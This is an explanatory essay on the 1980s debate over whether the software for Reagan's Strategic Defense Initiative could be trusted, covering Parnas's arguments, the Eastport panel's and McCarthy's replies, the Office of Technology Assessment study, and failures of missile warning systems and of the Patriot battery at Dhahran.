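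In a debate at MIT in 1985, according to Bowyer, Parnas compared the confidence he had in mind to a driver's confidence that the car will start when the key turns. In a 1987 letter to the magazine *Computer*, which Adams quotes, he added that people would have to know that the system would not fail catastrophically. Some analysts were estimating how many errors the finished software would contain, and he called their statistics "excellent diversions". A program may do its job despite a thousand misspelt messages or fail because of a single error, so the number of errors does not show whether it can be trusted.

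Governments would have needed to be sure beforehand that the defence worked. Reagan hoped that it would make nuclear missiles obsolete, but governments would have had to decide whether to give up their own missiles before they saw it in action. John Shore, the software engineer who made the calculation about adding eight-digit numbers, wrote in Neumann's digest that even if SDI worked perfectly, nobody could establish that it did. He concluded that it was absurd to promise that the United States would dismantle its missiles in return for SDI.

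McCarthy was right that nobody had a theorem. *Speaking as scientists*, a history of the debate, notes that the physicists who joined it appealed to fundamental physical laws, while computer professionals talked about complex systems and how people produce them. The premise about use and repair generalises from experience, so it is only as strong as the examples that support it.

### Use and repair

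Parnas called programming a "trial and error craft". He wrote that most programmers had learned to "think like a computer", writing down what the machine should do first, then next, and so on. This works for short programs. In longer ones, the next step often depends on what has happened so far, so the programmer has to remember every way the computer might have reached that point. Twenty yes-or-no choices in a row allow more than a million routes through a program.

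When several computers work at once, their steps can happen in many different orders, so there is no single sequence to think through. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle flight that was delayed because the computers had carried out their steps in an unlucky order. He thought only extensive testing could begin to sort out the possibilities.

Programmers therefore didn't expect to be right the first time. Lin told Mohr that "no program works the first time". They spent at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. Companies released software when the rate of new errors had fallen to a level managers could accept, and told users how to avoid the remaining bugs until the next version.

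There was a good deal of evidence that tested systems could still fail when first put to real use. In a letter to Congress that Adams quotes, engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote that new equipment rarely performed reliably when first connected to the telephone network, even after rigorous tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* gives a later example. In 2007 six F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii towards Japan for the first time when their computers crashed as they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots lost their navigation and much of their communications, but the weather was clear and they followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Programmers fixed the fault within 48 hours.

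The date line was well known, and the F-22's developers had plenty of opportunity to test the aircraft, but the fault appeared only when pilots did something new with it. A fix within 48 hours was quick enough in this case, but it would have been useless in a missile attack.

Correcting one error can also introduce another. Lin's article, as Adams reports it, put the chance of this at between 5 and 50 percent. If that chance is *p*, removing *N* errors takes about *N*/(1 − *p*) repairs, because programmers must repair the new errors too. For 1,000 errors, that is roughly 1,050 repairs at the low end and 2,000 at the high end. The range is too wide for a precise calculation, but it suggests why one round of testing isn't enough and software needs further use after each set of repairs.

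Moore offered a counterexample from his own work, a system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets if they threaten populated areas. He had written most of its central software. He said in Neumann's digest that nobody could fully test it, because that would mean blowing up a missile. A failure could kill thousands of people or destroy a space shuttle by mistake. Moore nevertheless judged the risk acceptably low, and pointed out that the existing early-warning system could not be fully tested either.

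This is a fair objection to the premise as Parnas sometimes worded it, since engineers can trust a system without testing it in every respect. But Moore's system dealt with rockets whose owners told the range what they were launching and had no wish to deceive it. Rockets also sometimes go astray, as the Mariner 1 probe to Venus did in 1962, so such systems get some real use. The first real use of an early-warning system could reveal unexpected errors, as it did when the radar at Thule mistook the Moon for incoming missiles.

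The premise is easier to defend in a weaker form, which is that people can have high confidence in large software only after it has been tested or used in conditions close to those it must work in. A launch range can provide those conditions. Missile defence would still fail the requirement unless its supporters could find tests close enough to a Soviet attack.

### What the Navy project taught Parnas

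Much of the evidence for the premise came from software written using methods Parnas thought were bad. A supporter of SDI could reasonably have answered that better methods would produce programs that needed far less repair. Parnas took this possibility seriously, partly because he had invented some of those methods.

In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to show that academic ideas about software would work on a real military program. His team would write a second version of the software for the A-7 attack aircraft so that the Navy could compare it with the original. The team would first write a complete statement of what the software had to do, then divide the program into modules, each hiding one design decision from the rest, so that a programmer could change one module without understanding the others. They would specify each module precisely before writing its code.

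The Navy expected the project to take two to four years, but eight years later it was still unfinished. The team had shown that it could write the requirements and specifications, and other projects were using its documents as models. It had not yet shown that the methods produced reliable code that was fast and small enough for the aircraft. Parnas concluded that good methods reduce errors and the need for testing but eliminate neither.

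He also learned that the methods were harder to apply than to teach, because designers can hide a decision inside a module only if they know they will face it, and they know that only if they have built something similar. The team found it unexpectedly hard, for example, to design a module that hid the mathematical model of the Earth's shape, because nobody had designed one before. Requirements were just as difficult, since people often couldn't decide what they wanted until they had tried a working system. SDI's designers would face both problems, because nobody had ever built anything like its battle management software.

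Parnas wrote "I am not a modest man", then said he could not build the missile defence system even with all the resources he wanted. He didn't expect 20 years of research to change this.

One late project is weak evidence about what all future methods can do, and a critic might say it mostly shows how hard it was to work within the limits of a 1970s aircraft computer. It is better evidence for the narrower claim Parnas needed, because an expert using the best methods of the time, on a type of program the Navy already had, still expected to test the result in the air.

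### Proofs without a specification

Parnas had followed research on proofs of correctness for 20 years, and he gave several reasons why a proof wouldn't help, even though it would cover every case and a realistic test would require a war.

Parnas had only seen proofs of programs well under 500 lines long. Verification researchers would have called a 500-line program large, but it was small for SDI. The proven programs also did clearly defined mathematical tasks and avoided features that practical programmers used every day. He had never seen a proof of anything like the program that models the Earth's gravity for a missile's guidance. He also doubted that anyone should rely on very long proofs, because even mathematicians publish mistaken ones and nobody but the author would read a proof about SDI. De Millo and colleagues had made much the same objection in 1979.

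Even if the program had been small enough to prove correct, there was no specification to prove it against. Parnas agreed with Smith that a proof would not reveal mistakes in a specification, but he based this view on his experience of writing specifications rather than on a general theory of models.

Unlike Smith, Parnas also objected that the software would have to keep working while the enemy destroyed parts of the system it ran on. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and he thought its assumptions were extremely unrealistic.

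Researchers could already prove some things about groups of computers that include faulty ones. In a problem known as Byzantine agreement, the working computers must reach the same decision even though the faulty ones send them false messages. In the standard version, they can always do so if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty. Such a proof is useful when engineers have good grounds for a limit on the number of failures. An enemy with enough weapons could exceed any limit the proof assumed, and the proof would no longer apply.

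Since 1985, researchers have formally verified programs many times longer than 500 lines, but the objections about specifications and unknown damage never depended on program length.

### Artificial intelligence and automatic programming

Some people in the SDI organisation thought that computers would write the software. Major Simon Worden said that "a human programmer can't do this" and that the organisation would develop AI systems to do it, a remark that Lin quoted in *Technology Review* and Neumann's digest reprinted. The program would still need debugging, and Worden thought "that would have to be AI too".

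Parnas answered that people used the term AI for two things. One was any use of computers to solve problems that had previously required human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but each success seemed to depend on careful study of one problem, and he could find no general technique to apply to missile defence.

The other was a style of programming in which researchers asked human experts for their rules of thumb and wrote these into a program. Parnas considered this dangerous. The experts' rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and researchers added a new rule whenever they found a case the old ones didn't cover, which made the program's behaviour hard to predict. The success people kept citing was a program that worked out configurations for VAX computers, and he had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. For SDI there might not even be experts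 to ask. Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at objects in ballistic flight.

Automatic programming meant that a person would write the specification and a computer would produce the program. Parnas observed that in the 1940s the phrase referred to a tool that punched holes in paper tape from short written codes. Later it meant translating languages such as FORTRAN into machine instructions. He argued that each advance gave programmers a more convenient language, but they still had to write the programs. He thought a computer given only a description of the desired result, without the steps for reaching it, would produce programs too inefficient for a system with tight deadlines.

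The SDI panel did not dispute much of this in 1985. Horning reported after his visit that its members accepted that AI, automatic programming and verification together would not solve the problem. They hoped instead to design the defence around what software could do.

Parnas's view of automatic programming is now badly out of date. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and people can ask for a program in ordinary English without describing the steps. His claim that AI had no general techniques is also out of date, because researchers now use similar methods to train AI models for very different tasks. These models learn from examples instead of relying on rules collected from experts, so his main criticism of rule-based programs doesn't directly apply to them, though his worry that nobody could predict when such programs would fail fits them rather well.

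AI systems that write code often run it, look at the errors and try again. This is the trial and error that Parnas described, done much faster, and it works best when the code can be run against something realistic. Neither the programmers of 1985 nor an AI system would have had a Soviet attack to test the software against.

Faster programming would not have supplied a specification either. Parnas wrote that "we do not have the information to write specifications that we can trust", and that automatic programming does not help in that situation. An AI system that wrote ten million lines overnight would still need to know what Soviet decoys would look like to an infrared sensor. Given a list of known decoys, it might suggest some that the engineers had missed and could write software to deal with every one, but it could not tell them whether the list was complete, because that depended on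 what Soviet engineers had built and kept secret.

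## How did SDI's supporters answer, and do their answers hold?

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, accepted much of his case. In December 1985 it told the SDI organisation that software of this size was bound to contain errors. It expected no breakthrough that would let programmers write "10 million lines of error-free code", and it agreed that nobody could test the system at full scale short of a war. It still concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be ready within several years.

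Parnas took the defence roughly as its planners described it and asked whether anyone could trust the software. The panel instead asked what sort of defence would make the software easier to trust. This was a sensible question for engineers, and it led to the most serious reply Parnas received.

The reply did not rely on proofs of correctness, so Richard Lipton could sign it without contradicting what he had written with De Millo and Perlis in 1979. The panel recommended proofs only for a few critical pieces of software, such as the part that releases weapons. It also complained that some software engineers cared more about making their subject resemble mathematics than about building systems that work despite faults.

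### Weapons first, software later

The Eastport Study Group was harshest about the companies that had drawn up designs for the SDI organisation. The companies had begun with the sensors and weapons and treated battle management as something to add at the end, for less than 5 percent of the total cost. The group thought nobody was likely to build these designs successfully, because "they demand excessively sophisticated software and can not be adequately tested". So the group and Parnas largely agreed about the designs that existed in 1985, but disagreed about whether a better one was possible.

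The panel wanted a defence organised like an army, in which the commander-in-chief doesn't direct every soldier. It was answering the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which had just described missile defence as a "single organism" that would coordinate perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond. Orbiting platforms could form small battle groups, each tracking and attacking the missiles below it. A group's members might exchange detailed measurements every hundredth of a second, but they would send only a summary up the chain of command, about once a second.

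This would work because radio signals travel much faster than missiles. A signal crosses a group 300 kilometres wide in a thousandth of a second, during which a missile travelling at seven kilometres a second moves seven metres. Coordination over longer distances takes more time but is less urgent, since a platform has no immediate use for the details of a launch far beyond its range.

The computers also would not all need the same complete picture of the battle. A missile defence can lose track of a few objects and find them again with fresh sensor readings, whereas a bank must record every transaction because losing even a small one makes its accounts wrong. The panel expected software built on this principle to be simpler and an error in one group to do only local damage.

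### How much does coordination gain?

Platforms that act independently waste shots, because two may fire at the same missile while another escapes. The panel studied this for the boost phase, using a preliminary analysis and simulations in which each platform chose targets from its own sensor data. The platforms needed only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence to destroy the same number of missiles.

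The Eastport Study Group thought this trade-off was worthwhile. Sensors and weapons would account for nearly all the cost of the defence, so designers would be tempted to save money on them by writing cleverer software. The panel warned that the country might then get a "cheaper" system that didn't work.

The 20 percent figure is hard to assess because, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted in its 1988 study, nobody had released the analysis or assumptions behind it. A simple calculation shows that the assumptions matter. If 100 platforms each fire one perfect shot at one of 100 missiles, chosen at random, they destroy about 63 missiles on average. A coordinated defence could destroy 63 with 63 shots, so the uncoordinated one uses almost 60 percent more. Platforms that fire at the nearest missile, or wait to detect which ones survive, should do better. The panel's figure is therefore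 plausible, but it depends on how the platforms choose targets and how quickly they can detect which missiles have been destroyed.

The estimate also applies only to the boost phase. Later in the flight, coordination can be worth much more. The Office of Technology Assessment gave an example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets. One warhead is heading for each of 500 targets, and three for each of the other 500. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss.

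If the interceptors choose warheads at random, each warhead has a 50 percent chance of being stopped, so about 250 of the lightly attacked targets survive. A target facing three warheads survives only if the defence stops all three, a one-in-eight chance, so about 62 of those survive, for a total of 312. A coordinated defence first uses 500 interceptors to save all the lightly attacked targets. It then assigns the remaining interceptors in threes and saves 166 more, for a total of 666.

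In this example, coordination more than doubles the number of targets saved. The SDI organisation later planned to use this tactic, known as adaptive preferential defence, in the first stage of its system. The tactic requires the defence to determine where each warhead is heading and to tell warheads from decoys.

The panel's design gave up coordination where it seemed to matter little, but kept some in midcourse so that no area would face too many warheads in the final phase. The panel thought this could substantially reduce the number that got through. It also admitted that this part of the software would be hard to test directly, so engineers would have to rely on simulation.

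### From one platform to a thousand

The panel also offered loose coordination as its answer to the lack of a realistic test. If platforms or battle groups can act independently, engineers can test them one at a time. If each one works, the panel argued, "its independence allows one to infer that the whole will work also".

The panel pointed out that the United States already relied on this reasoning for its own nuclear missiles. Nobody had fired them all at once, but if one type had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could assume about 80 percent would do so in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's. The country also had bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, so a Soviet countermeasure against one would leave the others unaffected.

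When its assumption holds, the inference makes it possible to predict how a whole defence will perform without testing all its platforms together. Suppose a defence has 1,000 platforms, and each has a probability of 0.8 of working, independently of the rest. The expected number working is 1,000 × 0.8 = 800. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that number, is √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 12.6. The chance that fewer than 750 work is less than one in 10,000. The chance that none works is 0.2 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is effectively zero.

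Now suppose that every platform runs the same software, and there is a 5 percent chance that it contains a fault the attack will trigger on all of them. The expected number of working platforms falls only from 800 to 760, but there is now a 5 percent chance that none will work. Building 2,000 or even 10,000 platforms would not reduce that chance.

The Office of Technology Assessment explained why software is especially prone to this. Many reliability calculations assume that parts fail at random, like light bulbs. But a program fails when an input exposes an error in it, so an identical copy given the same input will fail in the same way.

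### Would small tests find the shared fault?

Whether tests reveal the fault depends on what triggers it. If any missile launch triggers it, the first test reveals it and engineers can repair it. If the trigger is a type of decoy that only the Soviet Union has, or a number of objects that only a full attack would produce, tests of single platforms will miss the fault every time. Sixteen successes in 20 tests are then just as likely with the fault as without it, so engineers can't learn from the results whether it is there.

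Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the fault exists, and that engineers would recognise it whenever it appeared. If each test has a 10 percent chance of triggering an existing fault, 20 tests in which it doesn't appear reduce the chance that it exists to about 0.6 percent. If no test can trigger it, the chance stays at 5 percent however many tests engineers run.

Separate battle groups do remove one important source of trouble. The panel noted that systems with complex interactions often work under light loads but fail under heavy ones, when delays and faults combine in unexpected ways. With fewer connections between groups, fewer such combinations can occur, and tests of a single group reveal more about the whole system. But the software on platforms that never exchange messages can still contain the same programming error or the same false assumption about Soviet decoys.

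The comparison with offensive missiles is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Those missiles can share faults too, so the panel's 80 percent was a little less reliable than the calculation suggests. But a missile does much the same thing on a test flight as it would in a war. It flies to a fixed, undisguised target chosen in advance. A defensive platform has to find and identify objects that the enemy has designed to deceive it, and testers can include only the deceptions they know about.

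To guard against shared faults, the panel proposed that different companies build different platforms with their own hardware and software, so that an error in one would be unlikely to occur in the others. Suppose four companies each write software for a quarter of the platforms, and each version has an independent 5 percent chance of a disabling fault. The chance of losing at least a quarter of the platforms rises to about 19 percent, but the chance of losing all of them falls from 5 percent to about 1 in 160,000.

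This calculation again assumes independence, this time between teams of programmers. The Eastport Study Group recommended research into whether different teams make the same mistakes, and said that shared mistakes would count against the method. Programs with no coding errors in common could still all fail if they were written from the same mistaken description of a Soviet warhead.

Diversity can also introduce new failures. The Office of Technology Assessment described an early attempt to launch the space shuttle, which carried four computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program as a backup in case that software failed. Twenty minutes before the planned launch, the fifth computer could not synchronise with the others, and NASA had to postpone the flight for a day.

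### Simulated attacks on real platforms

The panel also wanted extensive simulation, because it didn't expect tests of parts to be enough. Fast computers would run the actual battle management software through very large numbers of simulated battles. "Red teams" would invent attacks, and the simulators would inject errors and destroy components to test how the software responded. NASA had found this kind of deliberate disruption valuable.

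The panel proposed to continue testing after the defence was in orbit. In what it called in-line testing, engineers would send simulated sensor data to the real platforms and simulate the effects of their weapons. This is better than a simulation on the ground because it uses the computers and communication links that would have to work in a war. It could reveal a failing component or a bad software update. However, the simulated attacks would test the software only against what the modellers had thought of.

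The Eastport Study Group wrote that simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing if done with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse". It advised the SDI organisation to build several simulators so that engineers could find mistakes by comparing their results. But it also wanted all the simulators to use the same models, so that similar inputs would give similar results. Comparing them could therefore reveal a programming error in one simulator but not a false assumption in the shared models.

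Engineers usually check a simulation by comparing its predictions with what happens. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment could not see where they would get the data to do this for a nuclear attack. They would have needed observations of many missiles launched at once, of the disturbances from nuclear explosions and of Soviet countermeasures. Simulator tests would show that the software was undependable if it kept failing them. Repeated successes would justify some confidence, but nobody could measure how much.

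The panel also wanted several teams to build prototypes of the battle management software, each starting with about 25 person-years of work. It quoted a rule from Frederick Brooks, a leading software engineer: "Plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow." This was good advice for finding out which designs were practical. But the panel accepted Horning's point about larger systems, so a successful prototype would give only a rough idea of whether the full version was feasible.

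Brooks told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why people could not build SDI's software with existing methods. His opinion carried weight because he had spent years explaining why large software projects go wrong. As the Office of Technology Assessment quoted it, though, his statement was about building the software and did not address whether anyone could know it would work.

### John McCarthy's drafts

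John McCarthy wrote three drafts in 1985 developing his argument that no principle of computer science ruled the software out. The drafts, which survive in an archive of computer files from Stanford, are unfinished, repeat one another and sometimes contradict one another, so they show how he was thinking rather than a settled position.

In *Computing for SDI* (July 1985), McCarthy argued that programs could work reliably even if nobody could test them in a war. Many existing programs had parts for handling emergencies that were too dangerous or expensive to create as a test. Engineers made these parts reliable by simulating conditions harsher than the real ones and by proving some of the code correct. He thought first-class people making a determined effort had an excellent chance of doing the same for SDI. He also argued that the critics couldn't know how hard the software would be, because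 nobody had yet chosen the sensors and weapons.

McCarthy was partly answering people who had claimed more than Parnas did. In *Statement on SDI* (August 1985), he quoted the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, who had told *Science* that there was no valid prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. McCarthy replied that no principle rules out any particular number of correct lines. This is a good answer to Ralston, but not to Parnas's weaker claim.

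The point about undecided sensors and weapons also weakens both sides' claims. If nobody knew what the software had to do, critics couldn't show that it was impossible, and supporters had little basis for saying that the chances were excellent.

McCarthy's main example was the software that AT&T used when the American telephone network changed to electronic switching. In the July draft, the program has about 10 million instructions and worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. In the August draft, it has close to 50 million lines. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, similarly told the Senate that existing systems on the ground had already shown most or all of the essential features of SDI's battle management.

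Some engineers who worked on the telephone system disagreed. In their letter to Congress, they wrote that new equipment rarely performed reliably at first, and estimated that newly installed software had about one error per thousand lines, even after extensive testing. The Office of Technology Assessment added that telephone companies can put an old exchange back into service if its replacement fails, and reroute calls while programmers make repairs. A telephone network can therefore become reliable after it goes into use, but a missile defence would have to be reliable beforehand.

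In *Computing for SDI*, McCarthy wrote that the programs would have to adapt to errors in the models of enemy weapons and of the physical environment, and he thought this made mathematical verification especially important. He proposed writing the simulated environment as a program, so that people could prove how the defence would behave when the two programs interacted. This is more ambitious than verifying the defence software alone, because the proof could cover every attack the simulated environment allows. But it would not cover attacks the environment leaves out, which is the gap Smith described in Budapest that same summer.

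By December McCarthy was trying a different argument. In another draft, also called *Statement on SDI* (1985), he suggested that hardware had caused far more failures in the space programme than software had. He also suggested that software was a fairly small part of the cost of most military systems, so there would be plenty of room to spend more on it. He proposed a survey to find out what share of past failures, delays and overspending was due to software. He admitted that until somebody did the survey, his impressions came merely from "having read the newspapers".

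Such a survey would have been useful, but a favourable result wouldn't have settled the matter. Most of the systems he had in mind had been through repeated tests and missions, so if use and repair make software reliable, as Parnas thought, those systems should have had a low rate of software failures.

### The debate at MIT

In October 1985, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility organised a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on whether anyone could meet the computing requirements of "Star Wars". Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum argued that nobody could. Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport panel, and Charles Seitz, who had put together its report, argued that it was possible.

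The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, explained that planners wanted the defence to maintain a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, and part of the audience laughed. Computers that are far apart struggle to keep identical records of a fast-changing scene, especially if an enemy is attacking the links between them. Seitz's side could reasonably answer that the panel had rejected the idea that every computer needed the same records.

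Seitz argued that architecture mattered much more than programming methods. According to Bowyer, Seitz recommended a hierarchy because people understand hierarchies well and can build and test them in separate modules. A hierarchy would also suit the flow of information, from many raw sensor readings at the bottom to a few decisions at the top.

Cohen cited the space shuttle as a system that depended on large, complex software. Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch up to the last second, but that a president can't telephone the Soviet Union and ask it to delay a nuclear war. He answered the argument from independent platforms with the point about shared design errors that he made to the Senate that December.

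Bowyer, who warns that he is oversimplifying, sums up the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He thinks Seitz never really dealt with testing. That may be fair to Seitz's performance in the debate, but it is too hard on the panel, which discussed testing repeatedly in its report. The panel had a method for inferring how the whole defence would perform, but the method assumed independence, which tests of separate parts couldn't establish.

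### The assessment for Congress

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine SDI, including its software. The study's advisory panel included both Parnas and Seitz, along with John Shore and Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for the software of an earlier American missile defence. The advisers did not have to endorse the report, for which the Office took sole responsibility. The unclassified version came out in 1988.

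The study examined why people trust some large software systems and found seven features that these systems tend to have. People have used them heavily and in harsh conditions, their surroundings are predictable, and a failure does little harm. Their requirements stay fairly stable, and they develop from earlier systems that engineers understand well. Their design is simple and their development is disciplined.

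The telephone network had all seven features. SDI lacked the first five, and nobody could judge the last two because there was no design yet. The authors didn't claim that a system needs all of them, but they knew of no successful system built under the same combination of constraints as SDI.

They were particularly doubtful about confidence gained in simulators. They observed that nobody would license a pilot who had spent many hours in a flight simulator but had never flown an aircraft. A simulator can show that a pilot is ready to try flying an aircraft, but the equivalent test for missile defence would be a nuclear war.

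The Soviet Union could also force changes to the software. Whenever it introduced a new decoy or missile, American programmers would have to revise the software and test it again. After enough changes, they might create errors faster than they removed them and have to start again. This is a problem for the panel's plan too, because the panel wanted a system that could evolve continuously for decades, and tests of last year's software are weaker evidence about this year's.

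The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there might always be unanswerable questions about how dependable the software was. It also doubted that the system would pass even the more realistic tests possible in peacetime, and it saw no sign that better methods would change this soon. SDI officials replied that the problems were manageable, and pointed out that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis system without complete tests.

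### A "significant probability"

Most of the attention went to one sentence of the study, in which the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the defence had a "significant probability" of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined this in brackets as a probability "large enough to take seriously".

It also defined catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10 percent or less of what people expected. For example, a defence expected to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it destroyed only 1,000. It acknowledged that the 10 percent line was arbitrary and gave no number for the probability.

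The press began to report the findings in April 1988, and some reports made them sound stronger. Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, a short item based on a Washington Post story, said that the defence "likely would" fail catastrophically. An editorial in the same newspaper, Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure*, said there was "a very good chance" of this. By June the newspaper's news summary, Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), was more careful and said only that the software might fail.

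John Gibbons, director of the Office, and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, director of the SDI organisation, wrote a joint letter that the Washington Post printed on 5 May. They stressed that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI, quoted the letter that July in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988). It added that failure was only theoretically possible and the chances "remote".

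That was as misleading as the newspaper reports, but in the opposite direction. A risk can be unlikely without being remote. Few people would board an aircraft that had a 10 percent chance of crashing, for example. The Office had said that the risk deserved to be taken seriously, so the probability could be below one half but hardly negligible. The letter corrected the word "likely" but did not withdraw the finding.

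### A shield or a source of doubt

Whether a 10 percent risk of catastrophic failure is acceptable depends on what the defence is for. Suppose it is meant to stop 9,000 of 10,000 warheads, but has a 10 percent chance of stopping 900 at most. A government that has given up its own missiles and relies on the defence to protect its cities faces a 10 percent chance that at least 9,100 warheads will get through. But a Soviet general planning a surprise attack on American missile silos faces a 90 percent chance of losing most of his warheads and leaving the United States able to retaliate.

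Both sides could find their goal in Reagan's speech. Parnas relied on the words "impotent and obsolete", but Bowyer notes that Seitz preferred a passage in which Reagan announced a long-term research programme to begin to eliminate the threat from missiles. The Eastport Study Group wanted the first deployments, in the 1990s, to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, and did not expect them to be "near-perfect". Even for the decade after 2000, the panel described a defence good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure of success.

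McCarthy took the same view, writing in *Computing for SDI* that a defence need not be perfect to deter. According to *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had by 1988 set a modest standard for the first stage, requiring it to stop at least 30 percent of the warheads in a massive attack.

Parnas's argument has much less force against this goal, because a defence can worry an attacker even if nobody has extremely high confidence in its software. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the Soviet Union could not be certain the defence would fail, even though the United States could not be certain it would work. The Office thought the risk of a software failure might seem acceptable in the first stage, which would have little effect on the balance of power. But it didn't expect the United States to want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a defence that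 the country had little confidence in.

Supporters of the modest goal still had to show that it was worth the money. Soviet planners already had to allow for missiles that might not work. The Office of Technology Assessment also pointed out that the United States might be able to complicate Soviet plans more cheaply by making its own missiles mobile. A Soviet defence would also create the same uncertainty about American retaliation.

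The Office said the Soviet Union would have little reason for doubt if it had a secret countermeasure that it was sure would work, such as a bug that a saboteur had planted in the software. Such a bug would be a shared fault that only the attacker knew about, and the saboteur would have made sure that no test triggered it.

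## What does the record of missile warning and defence systems show?

Armed forces have run missile warning systems since 1960 and have used small missile defences in combat since 1991, so the two arguments of 1985 can be checked against experience. If Smith was right, some failures should come from things the designers left out of their model of the world, even though the software met its specification. Parnas's argument implies that defences become trustworthy through use and repair, and that people have least reason to trust defences that have never been used under realistic conditions.

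### False alarms, 1979 to 1983

NORAD's warning software was already very large when Parnas and Smith wrote. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the software ran on 84 computers, had over 10 million instructions and was five years late. When it indicated a possible attack, NORAD's commander could call senior officers into a conference to assess the threat. GAO lists five such conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, and the table also includes a Soviet alarm from 1983.

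| Date | What set off the alarm | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A rocket body falling out of orbit looked like a missile launched from a submarine | Model of the sky |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data reached the live warning system | Test procedure |
| 15 March 1980 | One of four missiles in a Soviet training launch seemed to be heading for the United States | Prediction of a real missile's path |
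| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty component changed the numbers in routine messages | Hardware and message design |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds looked like missile launches to a Soviet satellite | Model of the sky |

The Soviet alarm is the clearest case of a model failing to match the world. The Soviet Union had just brought into service a group of satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Shortly after midnight, one of them reported a launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. They think high clouds reflected enough sunlight to look like a rocket's exhaust. The designers had pointed the satellites at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but near the equinox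 that angle made the reflection much stronger.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and took no action. The explanation involving clouds is a reconstruction, but it fits what apparently happened the following year, when the Soviet Union added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different direction. Engineers later changed the software too.

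In November 1979, test software set off a false American warning of a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, a later defence secretary. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a telephone call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute from calling the President when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive calls this report a distortion. Staff had been using software that simulated an attack to test the computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD could never reproduce the failure.

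In June 1980 a hardware fault caused a false warning of attack. NORAD checked its communication lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A component that the Pentagon identified as a 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Command posts received warnings of 2 incoming missiles, and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

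These failures were faults in the machine and the way people ran it. Engineers can do more about such faults than about mistakes about the outside world, which were Smith's subject, so it is more useful to keep the two separate. If these also counted as model-world failures because nobody's model of NORAD allowed for test data on the live display or a chip that wrote twos, almost every failure would count. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, stopped using blank attack warnings to check its lines, and added checks on outgoing messages. GAO thought that these failures had been preventable, but it expected false reports of launches to recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". GAO (1985) told Congress in September 1985 that false events had not stopped.

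Smith's argument explains only some of the best-known alarms. A proof of correctness would not have prevented the others either, unless it covered broken chips and careless testing.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people. A Patriot missile battery was supposed to protect the air base at Dhahran but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the software handled time.

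When Patriot's radar first detects an object, the software predicts where the object will be a moment later and processes only the radar signals from that area, called the range gate. If the software finds the object there, it treats the object as a Scud. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer cut the number off to fit its 24-bit format. As Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out, the stored value was too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰, to be precise), so every tenth of a second lost roughly 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

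> 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles an hour covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO gives the shift as 687 metres, which implies a somewhat faster missile.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target fell outside the range gate and Patriot could no longer track it.

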